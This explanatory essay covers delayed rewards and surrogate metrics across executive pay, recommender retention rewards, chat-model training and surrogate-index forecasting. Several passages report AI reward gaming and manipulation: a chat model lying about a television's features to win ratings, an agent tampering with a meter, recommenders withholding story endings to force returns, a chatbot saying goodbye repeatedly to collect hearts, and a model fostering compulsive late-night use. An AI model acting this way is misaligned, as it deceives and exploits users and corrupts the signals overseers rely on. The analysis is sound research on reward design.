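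A company can make executives' shares and options vest later, and can require executives to keep some of their shares for a few years after they leave. It can also add a clawback, a right to take back pay if the results that earned it turn out to be false. Clawbacks do the least to prevent the behaviour in Stein's model, because companies usually tie them to accounting errors or misconduct, not to decisions such as skipping maintenance.

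The best evidence concerns vesting. Edmans and colleagues had linked ordinary vesting dates to small cuts in investment. Ladika and Sautner, in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, studied a much larger change. A US accounting rule adopted in 2004 required companies to count executives' options as an expense, including unvested options granted years earlier. Companies could avoid the expense on those older options by letting them vest before the rule took effect, and 723 did so. This removed 78 percent of the incentive their chief executives had from unvested shares and options.

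The rule applied from each company's first financial year starting after 15 June 2005. Companies whose year ended in December had to comply from January 2006, and those whose year ended in May from June 2006. The December companies were therefore much more likely to bring vesting forward in 2005, and the May companies in 2006, although the two groups were otherwise very similar. A general downturn would have affected both groups at once, so the researchers could check whether investment fell in the year when each group's vesting changed.

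The median company that brought vesting forward cut total investment by $14 million, reducing both research and capital spending. The cuts were larger where chief executives' incentives had shortened more. Soon afterwards, these companies reported higher earnings and beat analysts' forecasts more often, and their share prices rose in the short term. Over the next year, their chief executives exercised 65 percent more options and sold most of the shares they received.

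Although the timing was almost random, companies chose whether to bring vesting forward. A company that rewrites its pay plan to avoid reporting an expense evidently cares about its reported earnings, so its managers may have been more willing than most to cut investment.

*Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?* (Flammer and Bansal, 2017) looked at companies that moved towards more long-term executive pay. It used 808 shareholder proposals for such pay that were voted on at US companies between 1997 and 2012. Some were for shares or options with a waiting period. Others were for plans that typically pay half of an award at once and the other half years later, if the executive has met long-term goals.

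Companies whose shareholders strongly support a proposal for long-term pay probably differ from those whose shareholders reject it. But a company where the proposal wins 50.1 percent of the vote should be much like one where it wins 49.9 percent, so among companies close to the threshold, long-term pay is assigned almost at random. At Lucent Technologies, for example, a proposal passed in 2005 with 50.1 percent.

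Narrowly passing a proposal, rather than narrowly rejecting it, raised a company's share price by 1.14 percent on the day of the vote. Return on assets was 0.9 percentage points higher two to four years later, after a slight dip in the first year that wasn't statistically significant. Research spending rose by 0.4 to 0.5 percent of total assets, compared with an average of 3.9 percent before the vote. The companies also obtained more patents, and more of those patents were in fields new to them.

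Only 65 of the votes fell within five percentage points of the threshold, so the estimates are imprecise. The rise in the share price could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.9 percent. Even the middle figure, about $160 million for the median company in the sample, is surprisingly large for a vote that boards were free to ignore. Long-term pay did increase afterwards, but share prices may also have risen because investors welcomed the sign that shareholders could influence the board. Most of these companies were large and had activist shareholders, so smaller companies might respond differently.

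Still, the two studies have different weaknesses and their results agree. Investment fell when companies shortened executives' incentives, and research spending rose when they lengthened them. In *The Optimal Duration of Executive Compensation*, Gopalan, Milbourn and colleagues (2012) measured how long executives had to wait for the different parts of their pay. Shorter waits were correlated with more of the unusual accounting adjustments that raise reported earnings.

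### When the manager is about to leave

In the maintenance example, skipping a service saves 3 now and costs 1 in each of the next five periods. A manager who leaves after two periods, and is paid only on results up to then, gains 1 by skipping the service. A manager who is leaving immediately will do the maintenance only if their pay depends on results for at least four periods after they leave.

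Deferring pay to a date before a manager leaves the company can therefore shift the problem to the end of their tenure. Grants build up over the years. If they all vest by the time the manager leaves, the manager's wealth depends heavily on the share price shortly before departure, when the later costs will fall on someone else. Manipulation can grow as the departure approaches, even under a contract that balances the benefits of deferral against its costs.

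*Stock Option Vesting Conditions, CEO Turnover, and Myopic Investment* (Laux, 2011) uses a mathematical model to show that long vesting periods can encourage short-sighted decisions when the company might replace its chief executive before the options vest. An executive who would lose unvested options if dismissed has more reason to produce good results quickly and keep the job.

Pay that the company holds until after an executive leaves deals with both problems, if dismissed executives keep it too. But its value then also depends on the successor's decisions and the state of the economy. Executives will want extra pay for taking on that risk, and they learn less from the final amount about whether their own decisions were good.

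### Rewarding a return visit

For recommender systems, the later outcome is usually whether the user comes back. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, built around this measure. Separate models already predicted how each user would react to each video, such as how long they would watch and whether they would comment. Each time the app requests more videos, the new system chooses the weights for eight of these predictions, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted scores.

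The system's main reward depends on how long the user stays away. If T₁ is the time between the end of this visit and the start of the next, T₂ the gap after that, and so on, the system tries to minimize

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

The discount factor γ is 0.95, so the gap after the twentieth later visit still counts for about 36 percent of its length. Discounting applies only between visits. If it also applied between requests, the first choice in a visit with 50 further requests would get only 8 percent of the credit or blame for the user's next return.

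The reward arrives hours or days after the recommendations, and many other things affect it. People use the app differently at weekends, and a big news event can bring them back regardless of what they saw last time. Cai and colleagues therefore divide the actual time between visits by the time a separate model predicted, so that the system learns mainly from returns that were earlier or later than expected. They also train separate policies for very active and less active users, because the very active users would otherwise dominate the training.

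In a simulation based on real user data, users returned after an average of 2.04 days when a standard method chose the weights. A basic version of the new system cut this to 2.00 days when it counted only the next gap between visits, and to 1.96 days when it also counted later gaps, using a discount factor of 0.9. The full system cut it to 1.89 days.

In a live test lasting more than 100 days, people with the full system opened the app 0.45 percent more often than those with the standard method, and the number of daily users rose by 0.2 percent. Much of the gain appeared only after day 80. The share of users who came back the next day rose by 0.053 percent. These gains are small, but Kuaishou has enough users to measure them reliably. The test doesn't isolate the return reward's contribution, because the full system also rewarded watch time, likes and comments.

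Later systems have produced gains of similar size. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes another Kuaishou system, which rewards the long-run value of the relationship between a viewer and a video's author. In a late 2024 test, it raised watch time by 0.131 percent and weekly retention by 0.021 percent. According to the paper, a gain of this size means millions of additional active users, but 0.021 percent of even a billion users is 210,000 people.

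*Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025) links particular recommendations on Pinterest to users' later visits. If someone saves a picture and opens it again within a week, the method credits the recommendation that led to the save. Users reopen about 9 percent of saved pictures within that time. In a two-month test with 24 million users, adding this signal to the ranking raised the number of active users by 0.1 percent. The rule makes credit assignment manageable, but it ignores people who return for any other reason.

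### Coming back without being better off

A reward for return visits can correct a recommender that drives people away. But people may also return out of habit, or when a visit is barely worth their time, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) report a randomized experiment on how habit and self-control affect social media use. People who were temporarily paid to use social media less still used it less after the payments ended, which suggests that use is habit-forming. When people could limit their own future screen time, they cut their use substantially. The researchers estimate that self-control problems account for 31 percent of social media use. In a policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) argue for measures that help people act on their own long-run preferences.

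If that estimate is right, a reward for return visits strengthens a good deal of use that people would prefer to avoid. The remaining two-thirds or so is presumably use they want, so the reward still partly measures value. But a system that learns which recommendations bring people back is rewarded equally for both kinds of visit.

*Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) gives the example of a student putting off revision for an important exam. The best thing the platform can do is show nothing tempting, or nothing at all, so the student leaves. If the student then stays away until the exam is over, Kuaishou's formula records a very long gap and counts the visit as a failure.

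*SaFRO* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem in Kuaishou's search engine. Its reward counts a short gap before the next search as a good sign, along with a visit the following day. But users may also search again quickly because the first results were useless, so the whole reward is zero if the new search rewords the old one. This check works because a failed search leaves a trace in the data, which a visit the user later regrets often does not.

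### Showing the rater what happened

Developers of chat models could wait months to learn whether advice worked, but simulating the result is much faster. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called hindsight simulation. A user talks to the model and makes a decision, then rates the conversation only after another model has simulated the consequences.

Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. If the chat model falsely says that one set has it, and the customer is 90 percent sure this is true, the customer expects

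0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

where 1 stands for getting a suitable television and −1 for getting an unsuitable one. If the model tells the truth, the customer buys nothing and gets 0. An immediate rating therefore favours the lie. Once the customer learns what the television can actually do, the lie is worth −1 and the truth still 0.

An immediate rating depends on the customer's beliefs, which the chat model can change. The simulated outcome comes from a model that doesn't see the conversation, so a persuasive lie can't improve it. Liang and colleagues point out that this holds even if the simulation contains mistakes.

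In one study, researchers trained small Llama models to advise on shopping, restaurants and university courses, with a larger Llama model acting as both the customer and the simulator. When the customer gave immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training but the real value of customers' decisions fell. In the shopping task, both rose when the ratings were given in hindsight.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with help from one of two trained models. Participants rated the conversation once after deciding what, if anything, to buy and again after learning whether their purchase met their requirements. The value of a decision was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid.

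| | Model trained on immediate ratings | Model trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People initially rated the two models almost the same, although one left its users worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. No amount of immediate feedback would have revealed the difference.

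The task suits the method unusually well because the simulator only had to look up whether a product had a certain feature, and participants chose from a few set questions with prepared answers. To judge the tenant's legal argument about a deposit, a simulator would have to predict how the landlord would react and what a court would decide. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough where causes and effects unfold over several stages. Hindsight would also do little to reduce flattery that the user never recognizes.

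### Rewards for a whole conversation

Some of a reply's effects appear later in the same conversation. If a person asks for a program that splits a text file into words, a model that writes it immediately may remove punctuation and common words that the person wanted to keep. If the model first asks what the person wants, its first reply is less impressive but the program is better.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a model to take this into account. For each reply, a second language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns, and the reply's reward is the average, over several such continuations, of

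task success − penalty for length + score for engagement

The penalty limits how much the user has to read and write, and another language model scores engagement. In the file-splitting example, a judge that assessed only the immediate reply rated the hasty program above the question, but the reward that covered the next two or three turns was much higher for the question.

The researchers also trained a model on the same three measures without simulating any further turns. It did worse than the models whose rewards included simulated turns, which suggests that the improvement came from accounting for later turns and not just from a better choice of measures. Performance generally improved as the simulation went from one further turn to three, and two gave a good balance between performance and computation.

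Across writing, programming and mathematics tasks, performance was on average 18.5 percent higher than with the best alternative, a model instructed to ask questions. That increase is relative, and the absolute gains were modest. In mathematics, for example, accuracy rose from 12.5 to 16.5 percent. Interactivity ratings from a language model were also 46.3 percent higher, but the training had rewarded a similar score.

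The most convincing result comes from 201 people who wrote a document with one of the models over at least eight turns. Those who used the new model were 17.6 percent more satisfied and took 10.4 percent less time than those who used the original. Ratings of the original model declined as conversations went on, while ratings of the new one rose.

On a separate set of questions, the new model asked for clarification in 53 percent of ambiguous cases, up from 16 percent. But it gave a direct answer to only 72 percent of clear questions, down from 90 percent. Some participants in the writing study also complained that the model asked for information they had already given.

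The harms that worry critics of chat models also take much longer than two or three turns to develop. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) describes a user whose late-night chat grew into days of continuous conversation. The model repeatedly encouraged a sense of progress and urgency while the user's sleep and eating deteriorated. A three-turn simulation would have missed this, and one lasting days would have needed a realistic model of how a person loses touch with ordinary life.

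### Why trained models don't need patience

Deferred pay changes a manager's behaviour before any money arrives. The executives in Ladika and Sautner's study cut investment in the year their vesting dates changed, because they could work out how the new dates affected them. Deferred pay has this effect only if the manager understands the contract, wants the money and is willing to wait for it.

When a reward arrives, the training method makes the actions that led to it more likely, whether or not the model expected or wanted the reward. Delay makes it harder to identify those actions, a problem called credit assignment, but it doesn't tempt the model to give up and take a smaller reward now.

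A company can influence a single manager who never experiences a bad outcome, as long as the manager can foresee one, but a training method usually needs many outcomes, good and bad, that follow from different actions. The model may also have changed by the time those outcomes arrive. Cai and colleagues found that such changes made training unstable when the wait was hours or days, and they gave less weight to examples that no longer resembled what the system would do.

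The executive's problem of being paid for a successor's decisions also applies to trained AI agents, and it gets worse as more steps separate an action from its reward.

### One action among a thousand

Suppose an action raises the final result of a task by 1 on average. Each step of the task also moves the result up or down at random, typically by about 1. Many of these movements cancel out, so the total noise grows only with the square root of the number of steps. After 100 steps, the noise is about 10, which is ten times the effect of the action.

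To find out whether the action helps, a training method in effect compares runs that include it with runs that don't. With N runs of each kind, the uncertainty in the difference between their averages is √(2n/N). For the action's effect to be twice as large as this uncertainty,

N = 8n

| Steps that affect the result | Typical noise in one run | Runs needed with and without the action |
|---|---|---|
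| 1 | 1 | 8 of each |
| 10 | 3.2 | 80 of each |
| 100 | 10 | 800 of each |
| 1,000 | 32 | 8,000 of each |

A task of 1,000 steps needs 100 times as many runs as a task of 10 steps, and each run is 100 times as long, so the task needs 10,000 times as much experience in total. If the action's effect is half as large, the number of runs needed quadruples.

The same runs can provide evidence about all 1,000 actions, as long as the actions vary independently. But even if none of the actions had any effect, about 50 of them, or 5 percent, would pass this test by chance. Training would wrongly strengthen or weaken those actions until further runs corrected the mistake.

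A discount factor reduces the noise by giving less weight to later steps. If each of 1,000 steps brings its own noisy reward, a discount factor of 0.9 cuts the typical noise from 32 to 2.3. The method then needs about 42 runs of each kind, instead of 8,000, to detect the effect of an action that raises the next reward by 1. But if the benefit arrives 50 steps later, it counts for only half a percent of its size, and the method needs about 1.6 million runs of each kind to detect it.

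The systems that reward later outcomes have ways to limit the noise. Kuaishou compares each return with a prediction. If the prediction accounts for three-quarters of the variance, a quarter as many examples are enough. The simulated conversations of Wu, Galley and colleagues run for only a few turns, and a developer can repeat them from the same starting point. Other methods divide a final reward among the steps that led to it. *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* (Liu, 2024) describes one that passes credit for a user's return back to each recommended item, and *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes another that derives a reward for each turn from the outcome of a whole conversation. These methods learn the division from the same noisy outcomes, so they can reduce the problem but not remove it.

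Even platforms with hundreds of millions of users don't always find it worthwhile to reward later outcomes directly. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) concluded that return visits to Pinterest were too rare, too delayed and too hard to attribute to train on. They instead rewarded behaviour within a visit that tends to precede a return.

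### When looking ahead makes cheating worthwhile

Suppose that credit assignment works perfectly, and the agent that looks after a machine can also tamper with the meter that measures its output. Tampering costs 3 now, because the agent stops work to do it, and adds 1 to the meter reading in each of the next five periods. The agent's gain is

(γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵) − 3

This is the maintenance problem with the signs reversed, so the choice changes at the same discount factor, about 0.83. Above that value, the agent both maintains the machine and tampers with the meter, and below it, the agent does neither. With these numbers, no discount factor produces an agent that maintains the machine without tampering, because both actions give up some reward now for more later.

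Real cases won't match so exactly, but the longer horizon has the same two effects. The reward includes delayed harm, and the agent can gain from plans that lower its reward at first.

A recommender rewarded when viewers return quickly might learn to show the first half of a story tonight and the second half tomorrow. Viewers would come back sooner but wouldn't enjoy the story more. A recommender rewarded only for tonight's clicks wouldn't be rewarded for holding back the ending. Kuaishou's published results don't show that its system splits stories this way, but the tests measured visits and app use, which splitting stories would increase.

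Delaying the reward doesn't prevent multi-step exploits, even if training counts only one reward per action. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, agents could still learn such exploits when that reward reflected observed outcomes. It matters more whether the agent can influence the later measurement. For example, a chat model can't change whether a customer's television has 8K resolution, but a recommender helps form a user's habit of opening an app.

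Hindsight simulation makes the measurement harder to manipulate than most methods do, because the chat model can't improve the simulated outcome by persuasion. But the chat model can still steer customers towards whatever the simulator overrates. If simulated customers are always pleased with extended warranties, the chat model will learn to recommend them, which it can do without lying.

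## Predicting long-run outcomes from early measurements

Measuring survival in a cancer trial can take many years, so researchers often judge a drug by whether tumours shrink. Tumour size is then a surrogate, an early measurement used to predict a long-run outcome. Pinterest did the same when it rewarded behaviour that tends to precede a return visit, rather than the visit itself. A good surrogate avoids the wait for a late reward and much of the noise in that reward.

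### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction. They start from past records that include people's long-run outcomes, and estimate m(s, x), the average outcome among people with early measurements s and background characteristics x. They then take a new experiment that has produced only early measurements so far, give each participant the predicted outcome m(s, x), and calculate

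predicted effect = average m(s, x) in the treated group − average m(s, x) in the control group

If the outcome rises in a straight line with each measurement, and background plays no part, this becomes

predicted effect = c₁ × effect on measurement 1 + c₂ × effect on measurement 2 + …

where c₁ is how much the outcome changes in past records when measurement 1 rises by one unit and the others stay the same.

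Besides random assignment, the method requires two conditions. *Surrogacy* means that the treatment affects the long-run outcome only through the early measurements, so treated and untreated people with the same s and x do equally well on average. *Comparability* means that people with the same s and x do equally well on average in the new experiment and in the past records. Researchers usually can't check either condition when they make the prediction, because the past records don't include the treatment and the experiment doesn't yet include the long-run outcome.

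Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In a randomized trial in Riverside, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The researchers set the long-run results aside and tried to predict them from Riverside's early figures. They used records of 13,725 people in three other places to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments relate to later employment.

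| Quarters of data | Average effect so far (points) | Effect predicted by the index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The programme's effect faded over time, so a forecast that extended the effect from the first six quarters would have been almost twice the true figure. The index came within 0.3 points of that figure. But an analyst who used only the first three quarters would have predicted 4.2 points, and couldn't have known from the early data alone that three quarters were too few. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of surrogates that have already matched long-run results in several studies. They also calculate how much the estimate depends on the assumptions. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six-quarter data are compatible with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4.

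### Autoplay

Suppose a video service wants to increase retention, the share of users still active after six months. In its past records, retention is 2 percentage points higher among users who watch ten more minutes a day. The company tests autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, and viewing rises by ten minutes a day. Based on the past records, the company would predict a gain of 2 points. But autoplay also tires users, which lowers retention by 3 points, so the net effect is a loss of 1 point.

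The surrogacy assumption fails here because minutes watched don't capture the tiredness autoplay causes. Two people who each watch for an hour a day can't be expected to have the same long-run outcomes if only one of them has autoplay. Running the test on more users wouldn't correct this error, but it would make the company more confident in the wrong prediction.

A second measurement could correct the prediction. Suppose the company also asks users whether they feel worn out, and that in past records, among people with equal viewing time, a 10-point rise in "yes" answers goes with a 3-point drop in retention. If autoplay raises "yes" answers by 10 points, the index becomes 2 − 3 = −1, which is correct. Athey and colleagues similarly argue that for clickbait advertisements, clicks alone are a poor surrogate for purchases, and that combining them with time spent on the seller's website is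 likely to give a better one.

Comparability can fail even if the company measures everything that matters. If a rival service opens next year, tired users will be able to switch to it, and the same early figures will be followed by lower retention than before.

The past relation may also never have been causal. Suppose retention was 2 points higher among people who watched ten more minutes, but the extra viewing caused only 1 point of that. The other point came from free time, which makes people both watch more and stay longer. If a new feature adds ten minutes of viewing but no free time, and has no other effect on retention, it raises retention by 1 point where the index predicts 2. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that hidden causes like this lead to overestimates, and can make a change that lowers retention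 look good because it raises engagement. Sigerson and colleagues report that when researchers compared such predictions with the results of Pandora's 21-month advertising experiment, the predictions were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

Unlike a job training course, which ends, a platform's redesigned feed keeps affecting people after the early measurement, so the measurement can't capture the redesign's whole effect.

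### Checking the prediction against early arrivals

Users usually join an experiment over several weeks, so the company learns the final outcomes of the first ones before it has to decide. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, compares the surrogate index with methods that use these outcomes to correct it. One of them calculates

corrected effect = actual effect among early users + λ × (predicted effect among all users − predicted effect among early users)

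where λ sets how much weight the predictions get. In the autoplay example, the early users show an actual effect of −1 and a predicted effect of 2, the same as everyone else's. The bracket is therefore zero and the corrected effect is −1, whatever the value of λ. The correction gives up some of the index's precision, and it works only if the early users are like the later ones.

Chen found that it can be unsafe for a company to use the plain index whenever a test fails to detect a violation of surrogacy. In data from an e-mail marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, where the "long run" was only two weeks, the index was off by about 25 percent, and its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7 percent of the time. Yet the test detected the problem in just 11 percent of random splits of the data. It did detect the failure in an advertising experiment with 14 million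 users.

### Two weeks and two months at Netflix

The 95 percent agreement between short and long tests at Netflix comes from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*. The tests compared 1,098 versions of the company's personalization algorithms with the existing ones. For each version, the researchers used the first 14 days of a measurement to predict its average over 63 days, then compared the conclusion from that prediction with the conclusion from the full 63 days of data.

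The agreement rate overstates how well the method works, because about 79 percent of the versions had no statistically significant effect even after 63 days. A rule that always predicted "no clear effect" would have matched the 63-day results about 79 percent of the time. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. The index showed no clear effect for 86.5 percent of versions, so the two methods must have given different results for at least 7.5 percent.

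Of the versions that would have launched based on the index, 79 percent also showed a significant gain after 63 days. The index identified 65 percent of the versions that would have launched based on the longer test, and none that the longer test showed to be significantly harmful. Missing a third of the successes may be acceptable, since the researchers estimate that running about 53 percent more experiments would make up for it, and two-week tests allow up to four times as many experiments as 63-day tests.

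The 63-day average was also easier for the index to predict because the first 14 days make up 22 percent of it. The study shows that Netflix can save seven weeks when testing routine changes to its recommendations, but it can't show how well two weeks of data would predict an effect as slow as Pandora's.

Netflix has since built a measure that weights several early metrics by how they moved with the long-run metric in past experiments. According to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), the company checked the measure on 123 earlier A/B tests before adopting it and had calculated it for 257 tests by publication. Learning from experiments largely avoids the free-time problem, because random assignment gives both groups about the same amount of free time.

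If one group in an experiment contains keener users by chance, it will have higher early engagement and higher retention even if the change did nothing. Researchers can split each experiment in half and compare the early effect in one half with the long-run effect in the other, so that the same chance difference doesn't influence both. But Sigerson and colleagues point out that a company needs at least as many long experiments as it has early metrics to weight, and few companies have enough. Participants in their workshop often struggled to find a better predictor than the early value of the long-run metric itself.

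### New podcasts at Spotify

Spotify uses predictions of long-run outcomes to choose what people see. For each podcast, it multiplies the chance that a user will try the show by the number of days they are then likely to listen over the next 60. A hypothetical show with a 10 percent chance of being tried and 2 expected days of listening would score 0.2, while one with a 5 percent chance and 8 expected days would score 0.4 and rank higher.

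A new show has no 60-day results, so Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, first estimate them from how older shows performed. They update the estimate every day based on whether listeners return. If most new listeners come back in the first week, the estimate rises in line with the results of older shows that started the same way. The method also tracks how uncertain the estimate is, so data from ten listeners changes the estimate less than data from a thousand would.

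In a simulation with real listening data from 200 shows, this method did almost as well as a hypothetical system that knew all 60 days of listening in advance. A system that looked only at whether people returned on the second day did badly. The method also did badly when it started without data from older shows, performing no better than a system that waited 60 days for full results.

Spotify then ran a two-month A/B test. The comparison group's system also predicted 60-day listening, but was trained only on listeners whose 60 days were complete. For recently released shows, using the earlier data raised 60-day listening time per recommendation seen by more than 50 percent. Across the whole row of recommendations, days of listening rose by 7 percent, but slightly fewer people tried a new show, so the change would have looked like a loss if judged on first plays alone.

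The test version did not deliberately try out shows whose appeal was uncertain, so the gain came from better predictions. Spotify now uses the method for hundreds of millions of listeners. But like Kuaishou's return reward, it predicts whether people will come back, not whether they are better off.

### Survey answers as early measurements

A survey can capture something that viewing time misses, such as tiredness, but most users don't answer surveys, so a platform has to predict their answers. Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop where one platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of 0.2 with the real answers, which means they explained about 4 percent of the variation. A weak predictor can still improve a feed because random errors partly cancel out over thousands of posts, though errors that always favour the same kind of post remain.

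The wording of the question also affects the answers. Most posts pass as "worth your time" because that is a low bar, and people answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make others angry. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent.

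The evidence that survey answers predict long-run outcomes is weaker. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention, but other models were not, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence. There is better evidence for ranking by engagement that demands more of users. In 2012 YouTube stopped ranking by clicks alone and added watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long term.

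The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) defines long-term value by users' considered preferences, so a survey answer is direct evidence of that value even if it doesn't help predict retention. The report ranks preferences that users set themselves above survey answers, and survey answers above predictions of those answers. It also recommends outside surveys of regret as a check. This approach avoids rewarding a platform for visits people wish they hadn't made. But someone may sincerely want more of a feed that will make them unhappy next year, and only a later measurement would show that unhappiness.

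### From judging a change to training on the prediction

Suppose engineers propose 1,000 changes to a video service and use an index of early measurements to predict each change's effect on retention. For 999 of them, the prediction is exactly right, and the effects all lie between −1 and +1. The other change, autoplay, has a predicted effect of +2 and a true effect of −1. The prediction for a randomly chosen change will be correct 99.9 percent of the time, but a system that searches for the change with the highest prediction will always choose autoplay, which reduces retention.

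Training is a search of this kind, because it keeps strengthening the outputs with the highest predicted value. An error that hardly affects average accuracy can therefore determine which outputs training strengthens. If the errors are small and random, the option with the highest predicted value is usually still good, but less good than predicted.

Users of Meta's chatbot can respond to a reply with a heart, called a Love reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose this signal because it correlated with retention. New users who gave hearts to a share of replies 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8 percent higher odds of still being active 8 to 14 days after starting.

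The researchers trained a reward model to predict Love reactions. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta hadn't optimized for these reactions, the reward model's average score had a 0.95 correlation with the actual rate of Love reactions. The researchers then added the score to the chatbot's training reward, alongside helpfulness and safety.

| Weight on predicted Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
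|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly to a user who had typed gibberish. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

Love reactions did rise, so the reward model was still predicting roughly what it was built to predict. The link between reactions and retention is more doubtful. The A/B test measured reactions, and a love reaction to a good conversation may predict a return visit much better than one prompted by a cheerful farewell. Chai, another chatbot company, had tried nearly the opposite signal. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes reward models that predicted whether a conversation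 would continue, which Chai also compared on 30-day retention. Both signals can correlate with retention in past data, even though training on continued conversation encourages a chatbot to keep people talking and training on love reactions encourages it to say goodbye.

People can exploit a surrogate in the same way. One workshop participant told Sigerson and colleagues about a company that finds that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. If a team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, day-7 activity rises but no longer predicts day-60 activity as it did before.

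Optimizing a surrogate can still work when the system has few ways to exploit it. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index to decide which customers a company should target, then tracked revenue over 18 months. The resulting policy did well, but a policy optimized directly for the first one to six months of revenue didn't detectably beat the company's existing one. A targeting policy can only choose among customers, whereas a chatbot that writes its own replies has far more chances to find one that the predictor overrates.

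### Value functions and reward models

Reinforcement learning has its own counterpart to the surrogate index, called a value function. It estimates V, the total discounted reward an agent can still expect from a given state. Training can then score an action without waiting for the rest of the episode, by

next reward + γ × V(next state)

In the maintenance example with γ = 0.9, a neglected machine will lose 1 in each of the next five periods, so its V is 4.10 lower than that of a serviced machine. Skipping the service therefore scores 0.69 lower than doing it (3 − 0.9 × 4.10 = −0.69), and the agent can learn to maintain the machine without waiting for the losses to occur.

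The next state is the surrogate here, and it must meet the same two conditions. If the agent observes the machine's output but not its wear, V is the same for both machines and skipping scores 3. V also depends on what the agent will do later. If V was estimated when the agent repaired worn machines promptly, the estimate is too high once the agent has stopped repairing them.

In a game or simulation, experience corrects many of these errors. If V is too high for some state, the agent goes there, gets less reward than predicted, and training lowers V. If an agent's real results take six months to arrive, training can't correct V this way unless it lasts longer than six months.

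A chat model's reward model usually predicts people's immediate preferences, but a developer could instead train one to predict a later outcome, such as whether a tenant who asked for advice gets their deposit back. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a problem with ordinary reward models that this one would share. Developers fit the reward model to replies from an early version of the chat model, and training then moves the chat model towards replies that were rare or absent in the reward model's training data. Training itself therefore makes the early replies less comparable to the later ones. The paper proposes refitting the reward model in stages, giving more weight to the old examples that most resemble the chat model's current replies.

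Wolf and Kirk (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied the more common remedy of collecting new feedback and refitting the reward model. The chat model exploited the reward model's errors less after each round, though the improvements shrank. Their experiments used a controlled benchmark where new judgements were available at every round.

### Old results and new tasks

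How often a predictor needs refitting depends on how far the system has moved from the data used to fit the predictor. Spotify refits its models regularly, for example daily, and it gets new evidence each day about the shows it recommends. Meta limited the need for refitting by penalizing its chatbot for drifting far from the original model. A developer can also compare predictions with results as they come in, and stop using a predictor for training once its predictions diverge from the results.

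Refitting the predictor doesn't make slow outcomes arrive sooner. If users' outcomes take six months and a developer replaces its model every two months, the newest complete outcomes always come from a model three versions old, even if the developer refits the predictor every night. Early arrivals can't provide Chen's correction either, because no user of the current version has a final outcome yet.

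Predicting long-run outcomes is even harder when an agent's task is new. Spotify has thousands of older podcasts that show what a good first week looks like for a new one. Without that history, the early data were no better than waiting. An agent that reorganizes a hospital's appointments may have no such history. Its developer could record waiting times and complaints in the first month, but wouldn't know how they relate to patients' health two years later. To learn from experiments alone how much weight to give each of ten early measurements, the developer would need at least ten comparable reorganizations, each with two years of results.

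Records from related tasks may help, as records from other parts of California did for Riverside. The agent's individual steps may also be more familiar than its task as a whole. For example, a predictor trained on many software projects might recognize code that will be hard to maintain, even in a program unlike any of them. But the prediction is least reliable when the agent does something that nobody in the records has tried, and an agent trained to maximize the prediction has a reason to try such actions. Someone who understands how those actions would work has to forecast their outcomes.

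## Training on the next step with an overseer's judgement of the future

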